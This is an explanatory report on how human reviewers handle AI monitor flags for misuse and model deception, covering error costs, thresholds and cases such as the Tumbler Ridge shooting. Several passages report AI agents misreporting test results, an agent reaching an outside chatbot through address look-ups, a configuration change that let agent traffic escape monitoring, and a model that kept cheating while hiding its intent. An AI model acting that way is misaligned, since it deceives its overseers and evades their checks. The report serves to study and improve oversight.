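# Human review of AI-flagged deception and misuse: error costs, thresholds and reviewer calibration

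## How an AI flag reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run large AI systems use other AI systems, called monitors, to check how people use their products and how the products themselves behave. A monitor may be a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a full language model. It reads conversations and records of automated work, and raises a flag, or report, when the material may show misuse or deception. A person then reads the flagged material, decides whether the flag is right and chooses what should follow. Human review is needed mainly because monitors make many mistakes, and the measures that can follow, from a warning to a report to the police, can badly hurt someone who has done nothing wrong.

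Misuse means a user's attempt to use an AI system for something that its rules or the law forbid, such as planning an attack or writing scam messages. Deception here means that a model produces output that gives someone a false belief when the evidence suggests that the model represented the matter differently. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a code editor, might report that all its tests passed. The report is deceptive if the agent's working notes show that it had registered a failed test, but not if it misread the results. Monitors also flag agents for suspected sabotage and attempts to bypass security controls.

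### Misuse: from a message to a ban

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT where a city councillor holds public meetings and, some days later, how thoroughly the guards at such meetings search bags. A journalist or a nervous organiser might ask either question. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes what can happen to such a conversation.

Automated systems check content first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known bad material. A classifier typically returns a score that estimates how likely the conversation is to break the rules. The company sets a review threshold, and conversations that score above it go to a person.

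Running the strongest model over every conversation would be slow and expensive, so cheaper tools usually filter them first. Peyerl (2026) described this process in *Building the Future of AI*, a talk he gave as head of one of OpenAI's investigation teams. Classifiers run over all the data, together with embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. More capable models then grade what is left against a list of harms, and a person reviews the results last. That person may open an investigation, monitor something that could become a problem later, or dismiss a harmless case. Peyerl's team looks for organised abuse such as fraud and influence campaigns, and its routine may differ from that of the staff who handle everyday flags, but both kinds of work use cheaper methods to narrow down what the more expensive ones review.

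At the first human stage, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They work inside secure systems with limited access to user data. OpenAI says this wider reading is needed because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. In the councillor example, a reviewer who saw only one of the two questions would have little to go on. A year earlier, in a 2025 report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI had already said that it looked at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

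The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case to a more senior or specialised reviewer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page last updated in May 2026, lists warnings, limits on sharing content, and restriction or termination of access as possible responses to a violation. The choice depends on legal requirements, how serious the violation was and whether the user had broken the rules before. For an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, and it may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds.

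Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation before any referral, which is a report to the police or another outside authority. Staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user who intends violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the time. The user who asked about the councillor has named only a possible target, so a rule requiring all three would exclude the case, whatever else the conversation contained.

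Some users will receive a purely automatic decision. Peyerl said that a case that goes to the police probably needs a human in the loop, while fraud and scams allow much more automation. The two-stage process of monitor and reviewer is therefore usual for the gravest cases.

### Model conduct: from a transcript to a halted run

AI companies also use AI agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train new models. They worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use that position to do harm. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), describes the usual precaution. A separate monitor reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. The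 monitoring is called "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. Some companies also run monitors that block actions before they happen, but these generally stop one action at a time, and the agent can keep trying other ways.

Another layer of software often sits between the monitor and the human reviewer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory's pipeline for coding agents in which a strong language model first reads the agents' work, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Access to this reasoning is important for detecting deception because a reviewer can compare it with what the agent then told its user. A second automated stage filters, sorts and summarises the flags, so reviewers may receive one model's summary of another model's flag on an agent. A small team audits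 a minority of the cases that come through, on the order of tens a week, and can escalate them.

Few flags reach a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that companies have published about themselves. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50, which is one review for every 2,000 flags. The report estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding transcripts went up for review. Most flags may well be trivial or repeat one another, so these figures do not show that anything important was lost. They do mean that, for agents, the filter determines what happens to most flags far more than the human reviewer does.

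Review speed varies as much as volume. Anthropic's reviewers almost always look at a transcript within a week of its creation. Review began much sooner in an OpenAI incident from September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address look-up system. Pistillo and colleagues report that the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began.

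A reviewer of an agent's transcript can dismiss the flag, as with a flag on a user, but the other outcomes differ because there is nobody to ban. The company may investigate what the agent did and which systems it touched, fix the fault by closing a gap in the agent's permissions or changing the model's training, or pause the work. Confirmed deception by a model also has wider implications than misuse by one user, because thousands of other copies of the same model are probably running. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026.

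### The errors in numbers

To see what each stage contributes, suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which involve real misuse. All figures in this example are invented. The base rate, which is the share of all conversations, flagged or not, that involve real misuse, is 0.01%.

The monitor flags 90% of real cases (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%, so the reviewer sees about eleven harmless cases for every real one.

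A monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations looks excellent on paper, and newcomers often expect its flags to be right nearly as often. They are not, because the harmless conversations outnumber the real cases by ten thousand to one, and a tiny share of an enormous group is still a large group. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the relation is:

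precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If real cases were ten times as common, at 1,000 per million conversations, the same monitor would flag 900 of them and still flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so its precision would rise to about 47%. Readers can therefore learn little about a monitor from its published precision unless they also know the base rate.

Suppose the reviewer reads all 1,090 flags and confirms 80% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. She then acts on 72 real cases and 50 harmless ones, and dismisses 18 real cases and about 950 harmless ones.

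| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Monitor raises a flag | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Reviewer confirms the flag and acts | 72 | 50 | 122 |
| Reviewer dismisses the flag | 18 | about 950 | about 968 |
| Monitor raises no flag | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Review raised the share of real offenders from about 8% among flagged users to 59% among the 122 people who faced a measure. Even so, 50 of those people did nothing wrong, although the reviewer cleared 95% of the harmless flags she read. This is again due to the base rate, because harmless cases far outnumber real ones in her queue even after the monitor's filtering.

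If the monitor flags 90% of real cases and the reviewer confirms 80% of those, the true-positive rate of the whole system is 72%. This is exact because the reviewer's 80% applies only to cases the monitor has already flagged. If a filter discards some flags before a person reads them, as happens with internal agents, any real cases among them are lost and the rate falls further. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters.

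The reviewer's rates of 80% and 5% are the least certain part of the example, and real reviewers may do better or much worse. Pistillo and colleagues found that outside testers had probed the automated monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic reported that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

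### What the reviewer never sees

A false positive is a harmless case treated as real, and a false negative is a real case treated as harmless. The monitor and the reviewer each make both kinds of error, but with different consequences. When the monitor wrongly flags a conversation, a reviewer usually spends a few minutes reading it and the user loses some privacy. When the reviewer wrongly confirms the flag, the user may lose an account or be contacted by the police. The harm from each error depends on the deployment, but in the example, each of the monitor's 1,000 false positives clearly matters less than each of the reviewer's 50.

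Real cases that the reviewer dismissed are easier to find than those the monitor missed. The 18 dismissed cases are on file with a flag and a decision, so a second reader could find some of them by checking all 968 dismissals. The 10 that the monitor missed are unmarked among nearly a million other conversations. Even a perfect reviewer, who acted on all 90 flagged real cases and no harmless ones, would miss those 10 because they never enter the queue. Appeals don't help find either group, since only people the company has acted against have a reason to appeal.

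In practice, gaps of this kind have come more from material that never reached the monitor or its queue than from the monitor's poor judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one such case. A software setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging, so nothing went on to review. Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Anthropic could do this only because it still had the raw transcripts, and it needed a new round of automatic flagging before there was anything to review.

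*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. The evaluation organisation METR sent a staff member to test the monitoring for three weeks and found that changing one configuration variable made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored at all. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessors examine separately whether monitors cover the important activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether the company escalates and reviews the flags properly. In the running example, the 90% true-positive rate assumes that the monitor reads all million conversations. If it read only half of them, and the real cases were spread evenly, it would flag 45 real cases instead of 90.

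Some cases reach the review queue without a monitor flagging them. OpenAI accepts reports from users and outside parties, and its employees sometimes flag an agent's transcript themselves. These routes work best when someone other than the offender sees the result, as a scam victim does. Nobody else sees the conversation when a person plans an attack alone with a chatbot, and an employee who reads an agent's tidy but false report may have no reason to look further.

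## What a wrong decision costs in different deployments

In the running example, the monitor and the reviewer together miss 28 real cases and act against 50 people who did nothing wrong. Whether the system works well depends on what the cases involve and what action is taken. Wrongly warning 50 people for spamming is a nuisance, but sending the police to their homes is serious, and so is missing 28 cases if some of those users mean to kill someone. Before a company decides how much evidence to require, it needs to estimate how much harm each kind of error does and to whom.

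### Filling in a cost table

Each cost table covers one deployment and one action, such as a warning or a police referral. The company specifies the action first, because a mistaken referral harms a user far more than a mistaken warning. For each of the two errors, it then records who bears the harm, how large it is and whether anyone can undo it.

The people harmed by a wrong decision are rarely the ones who made it. A wrongly banned user loses an account, and an attacker whom reviewers miss may harm people who have never used the product. The company mostly risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so a table that lists only the company's losses leaves out most of the damage.

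Missed cases are harder to price than they look, because many dangerous-sounding users never do anything and the measure would not have stopped all of those who do. A rough formula is:

cost of a miss = *p* × *r* × *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the user goes on to do harm, *r* is the chance that the measure would have prevented it, and *h* is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50 users who make a serious threat later attacks someone, and that a police visit would prevent half of those attacks. On average, one preventable attack then happens for every 100 threats that reviewers miss, which is still a great deal of harm if each attack would kill several people. For a ban, *r* may be close to zero, since the user can open another account.

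The harm from false positives also varies. When a company wrongly refers people to the police, most are badly frightened, but a few are arrested or injured during the visit. Unlike an account suspension, which a company can reverse in a day, an arrest cannot be undone. Irreversible harms deserve extra weight when the estimates are uncertain, because the company cannot reverse them even if it later learns more.

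In the running example, the same reviewer errors cause different amounts of harm depending on whether the decision leads to a ban or a police referral. Suppose a wrong ban causes 1 unit of harm and a missed case causes 5. The 50 false positives then cause 50 units of harm and the 28 misses cause 140, about three-quarters of the total. Now suppose the decision leads to a referral. A wrong referral causes 20 units of harm, and a miss causes 10, because the police can stop some people whom a ban would not. The false positives then cause 1,000 units of harm and the misses cause 280.

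These totals depend heavily on the value assigned to a miss under the referral policy, which is the least certain figure. If that value is 100 units instead of 10, the misses total 2,800 and again outweigh the false positives. Two reviewers who value a miss differently can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about calling the police. Before converting these values into thresholds, a company can at least test a range of them to see whether its decision changes.

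### Four deployments

The harm from a wrong decision varies most for threats of violence in a consumer chatbot. The flagged user may be a novelist, an angry teenager or a future killer, and the possible measures range from a warning to a police visit. Acting against a harmless user and dismissing a real threat can both cause irreversible harm.

Suspected cyber abuse is different because honest professionals do much the same work as criminals. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, scans networks, steals passwords and writes attack code, just as an intruder does. But the tester has the client's permission, usually in a contract that the reviewer has never seen. A wrong ban can interrupt the tester's job and leave the client's weaknesses unrepaired. The ban can be reversed once the tester produces the contract, but the tester will have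 lost days of work.

A missed attacker can do far more damage. *The Criminalization of AI* (aicentral) quotes an August 2025 Anthropic threat report about a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In doubtful cases, temporarily limiting cyber tasks until the user proves authorisation disrupts an honest tester less than a ban would, and it still slows an attacker.

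When a reviewer wrongly concludes that a coding agent deceived its own company, engineers lose some hours and a paused project falls behind, but nobody loses an account or faces the police. If the agent did lie about its tests and the reviewer dismisses the flag, faulty code may go into a product, and other copies of the model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. Engineers can usually remove bad code if they find it early, but removal gets harder as more work depends on it.

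Retraining a flagged model is riskier than investigating it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. A company that retrains in response to flags could lose the evidence its reviewers rely on, whether or not the flags were correct.

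When an assistant that advises customers makes errors, the losses are small for each customer but spread across many. A bank's assistant might tell customers that an investment has no exit fee, just after retrieving a document that lists one. Each customer would lose a modest sum, and many would never find out why. Air Canada's chatbot caused a loss of this kind when it told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after he had travelled. The airline refused the claim, and in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Nothing in that case suggested deception rather than a mistake, and the passenger's loss was the same either way. The distinction matters more to the operator, because correcting a document may fix a mistake but won't stop a model from misleading people to close a sale.

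If a reviewer wrongly finds that a bank's assistant deceived customers, the bank may take a sound assistant offline and leave customers waiting for staff. If the reviewer misses real deception, the bank can later refund the fees customers paid because of it, provided it kept the conversations and contacts the people affected. The harm from bad medical or legal advice may be impossible to undo by the time the error is found.

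| Deployment | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Effect of a stronger measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence in a consumer chatbot | The user and family: a lost account after a ban, fear or arrest after a referral. A ban is reversible; an arrest is not | Possible victims: injury or death. Irreversible | A referral can prevent harm that a ban cannot, and hurts an innocent user far more |
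| Account bans for suspected cyber abuse | The professional and the client: lost work and delayed repairs. Mostly reversible | The attacked organisations and people in the stolen data: theft, extortion. Partly reversible | A ban stops honest work at once; a determined attacker may return under another name |
| Deception by a coding agent inside a company | The company: staff time and delay. Reversible | The company and later its users: bad code, or a fault shared by many copies. Harder to reverse with time | A pause costs time; retraining on a wrong finding may damage the model or hide evidence |
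| Deception by an assistant that advises customers | The operator and waiting customers: lost service. Reversible | Customers: many small losses, some large ones. Money is recoverable; health may not be | Withdrawing one topic costs little; withdrawing the assistant affects every customer |

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI flagged and banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

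The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first public account of that decision. In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. A spokeswoman later said a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

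O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, set out the company's position in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In its human review, the company found that the user had broken the rules but that the case did not warrant a referral, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" at the time. In the terms of the cost table, the case was a true positive for the ban and, in hindsight, a false negative for the referral.

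The ban achieved very little because Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she continued to discuss weapons and mass shootings with ChatGPT until the month of the attack. American prosecutors allege that she talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform, with a person who gave her advice and money for the attack. That person, whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, has pleaded not guilty.

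OpenAI's reviewers presumably could not see those Discord messages or the local police files. The police, who had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and temporarily removed guns from it, could not see the chats. A referral would have brought the two sets of warnings together, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before the letter and would refer the same account if it found it today. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider each for referral (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, and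 British Columbia's premier, David Eby, replied that the apology was necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. She allowed the parties to withhold instructions for making weapons and one person's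 name, but ordered them to file the rest of the complaints unredacted by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

The parties to the lawsuits also disagree about whose costs the company was weighing. A teacher at the school alleges that the executive Chris Lehane, or someone under him, made the decision, and her lawyer says that Lehane was thinking about public relations. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), another executive, Jason Kwon, denies that Lehane was involved and says that the investigations and legal teams, which report to Kwon, define the standards for referral. No court has yet tested either account.

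### Judging the decision apart from the outcome

Knowing the outcome makes the June 2025 decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this effect, called outcome bias, in experiments published in 1988. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, telling them everything the decision-maker had known and then the outcome. Students rated the same decision as better thinking when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

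Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of May 2026, describes a second OpenAI case, in which a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school with ChatGPT. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photographs of pupils he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since.

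The published details of the Texas case, which include a weapon, a location and identifiable victims, are at least as alarming as what newspapers have reported about Van Rootselaar's first account. If OpenAI should have referred one of these users on the evidence it had, it probably should have referred both. A reviewer who learned only from outcomes would conclude that the company was right not to refer the Texan and wrong not to refer Van Rootselaar, and would take the Texas case as a reason for restraint, when the company may simply have been lucky.

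None of this clears OpenAI. Some of its employees wanted a referral in June 2025, well before the attack, so their view was not hindsight. The standard they had to apply, which required an imminent threat, was also flawed. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew the date could hardly have called it imminent. Yet a warning eight months ahead would have been more useful than one the night before. A reviewer can apply a rule correctly and still miss a killer if the rule uses the wrong criterion, so training reviewers to follow this rule more closely would not have changed the result.

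### What the referral counts show

Mint reports that OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referring cases to the police. One case, which OpenAI had referred, involved a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. The company was referring about 15 to 30 cases a year at the time. Investigators wanted to contact the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's view.

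OpenAI stated in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no figure for arrests or charges. If the older estimate is right, the quarterly rate has grown between 27-fold and 53-fold.

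A lower bar for referral would produce such a rise. A better monitor, more users or more violent users would contribute too, and outsiders cannot separate these causes. They also cannot work out either error rate from a referral count. The true-positive rate requires the number of real cases the company missed, and the false-positive rate requires the number of harmless cases it could have referred by mistake. In the running example, the reviewer acted on 122 people, 50 of them wrongly. A much worse reviewer might also act on 122 people, 92 of them wrongly, and the published count would be the same.

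More detail would be of limited help, because it is often unclear what a correct referral is. OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites the arrest of a farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, the man allegedly talked for two months about plans to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent and that investigators received his queries without ChatGPT's replies. If he never attacks anyone, the referral may have saved a child, or he may never have intended to attack anyone, and a count of arrests would include him in either case.

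OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027 that may fill some of these gaps, but the company has not said which figures it will contain.

### More referrals or more restraint

One argument for referring more users to the police is that a mass shooting is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit that even a small chance of preventing a shooting can justify many visits. The police can also check things a reviewer cannot, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. A ban alone may make things worse, because the user moves to another account or another company's chatbot and the people who were worried can no longer monitor them.

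OpenAI's lawyers had real arguments for restraint, though. The company has said that over-enforcement can also cause harm, especially the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. If they expect a stranger to read those things and call the police, some will stop, including people whom the chatbot might have steered towards help. Penney (2016) found evidence of a similar chilling effect on Wikipedia, where readers viewed fewer articles related to terrorism after the exposure of American mass surveillance in 2013. The effect on distressed chatbot users could be smaller or larger, because confiding in a chatbot differs from reading an encyclopaedia.

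The rarity of attacks strengthens the argument for restraint in referring people to the police. If a company refers 1,000 people for violent talk and ten of them would have attacked someone, the police also visit 990 people over something they would never have done. Supporters of more referrals can argue that ten attacks are worse than 990 visits, but they also need to show that the visits would stop a good share of the attacks, and nobody has published evidence on that.

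One referral by Anthropic shows how hard individual cases are to judge. In August 2026 a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and informed the San Francisco police. He sent the message on a Friday afternoon, and the report reached the police the following Tuesday (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

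In late September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next night she mentioned a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home on a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both users may have been telling the truth. In each case a reviewer had an explicit threat, a named target and a mention of a weapon, which is more than most flags contain, but could not hear the user's tone of voice or ask a question. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* explains that the Florida law applies to threats made in a way that another person may view. If the woman thought she was writing privately, the company's reviewers may have been the only people who saw her words, and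 a court may have to decide whether that is enough for the law to apply.

Anthropic's standard also differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The policy does not require the harm to be imminent. In its report on government requests, the company uses a narrower test for emergencies, "danger of death or serious physical injury". Brinsa complains that the company has not published who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

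### A false positive that reviewers confirmed

Human review does not always catch a monitor's mistake. Kashmir Hill reported the best-known example, which predates current chatbots, in The New York Times in August 2022, under the headline *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*.

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed a swelling in his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. The photographs were automatically copied to Mark's Google account, where software flagged them as possible child abuse and a human reviewer confirmed the flag. Google closed the account and filed a report, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files.

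The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but he could not reach Mark because Mark's email and phone number both belonged to the closed account. Mark appealed and later sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company refused to restore the account, and he lost years of family photographs. Hill found a father in Houston with a very similar story.

Google defended the decision. One of its managers told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures and had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video must have shown a private family moment. The reviewers had looked at the images carefully and still got the case wrong, because the explanation was in a health provider's messaging system that they could not open. A ban like this one counts as a reversible harm in a cost table only if the company is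 willing to reverse it.

### Legal duties to report

American law helps to explain why Google reported so readily. Under 18 US Code section 2258A, an online provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for such material. Because it fines providers that knowingly fail to report and largely protects those that report an innocent person by mistake, a company that considered only its own costs would report every doubtful case.

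OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 200 police referrals in the following quarter. The two figures measure different things. Possessing an abusive image is a crime, and software can often recognise a known image with near certainty, whereas a violent sentence is seldom a crime in itself and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why.

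No general federal law in the United States requires a chatbot company to report a threat of violence. Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code permits but does not require providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge litigation want the court to recognise a duty like that of psychotherapists in California, who must act to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues the standard for therapists should not apply to it.

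The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. They must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. "Suspicion" and "likely" set a lower threshold than "credible and imminent", so a case like Van Rootselaar's could fall under the European duty without meeting OpenAI's old test. It is less clear how far a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting.

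In Canada the shooting led to demands for a rule of this kind. Eby asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must alert the police, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned OpenAI that the government would make changes if the company did not. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under planned online harms legislation. The pressure continued in November, when British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming government to continue the province's lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa for changes to the Criminal Code (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

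## Setting the thresholds for review and for action

Once a company has roughly estimated the cost of each of its two errors, it can work out how sure it needs to be before it acts. Besides the review threshold, it needs an action threshold for each measure, such as a ban, which is the probability above which it takes that measure. It finds both kinds of threshold by comparing the expected cost of each option for a case and choosing the option with the lowest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this rule for classifiers in general. Medical researchers had already used it in the 1970s to decide when a doctor should treat a patient.

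### Acting or doing nothing

Take one flagged case and call the probability that it is real *p*. Acting against a harmless user costs C_FP and leaving a real case alone costs C_FN. To keep things simple, correct decisions cost nothing. If the company acts, it is wrong only when the case is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

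(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for action depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, the company should act when the case is more likely real than not. Under the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and among cases right at that threshold, the company acts against 20 harmless users for every real offender.

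C_FN counts only the harm that the measure would have prevented, so a ban that is easy to get round is justified only when the probability of misuse is high, however frightening the conversation was.

### When a review is worth its cost

A reviewer gives the company another option. Suppose she confirms a share *s* of real cases and a share *f* of harmless ones, and each review costs *c*. (These rates describe the reviewer. The *f* in the earlier precision formula was the monitor's.) If the company follows her verdict, it pays for the review, for the real cases she dismisses and for the harmless ones she confirms:

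expected cost of review = *c* + *p*(1 − *s*) × C_FN + (1 − *p*)*f* × C_FP

Review is cheaper than dismissing the case unread when this is less than *p* × C_FN, which happens when

*p* > (*f* × C_FP + *c*) / (*s* × C_FN + *f* × C_FP)

This is the review threshold. There is also an upper limit, above which acting at once is cheaper than review:

*p* > ((1 − *f*) × C_FP − *c*) / ((1 − *s*) × C_FN + (1 − *f*) × C_FP)

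Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the same two limits for medical tests and credit them to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived them in 1980. A doctor should test a patient only if the probability of disease lies between the limits, treat without testing if it is higher, and do neither if it is lower.

Malaria shows why the upper limit can be low. The disease can kill a small child and the treatment is fairly cheap, so where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever is enough reason to treat. A test has a cost too, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that a clinician should use one only if the result may change the decision. Likewise, a company has no reason to ask a reviewer about a user it would ban whatever she concluded.

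The band between the two limits narrows as review gets more expensive, and it disappears when *c* exceeds

(*s* − *f*) × C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN)

This amount is always smaller than either error cost, so a review that costs more than the less costly error is never worth doing. Srivastava and Paul (2026) found an example of this limit in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, their study of fraud against AI agents that make payments. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and they assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running their detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system cost more than the payments were worth. They conclude that at these prices it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, but not to review each payment. The system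 cost less than the payments it protected once the median payment was above about five cents.

### The running example with costs

In the running example, let one review cost 1 unit, a false positive 50 and a miss 1,000. The reviewer, as before, confirms 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. The formulas then give three numbers:

- Review beats dismissal above 3.5 / 802.5, or about 0.4%.
- Action without review beats dismissal above 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8%.
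- Action without review beats review above 46.5 / 247.5, or about 19%.

Review should add information, but there is a 19% limit because this reviewer misses a fifth of the real cases she reads. When a case is quite likely to be real, the risk that she wrongly clears it outweighs the chance that she spares a harmless user from action.

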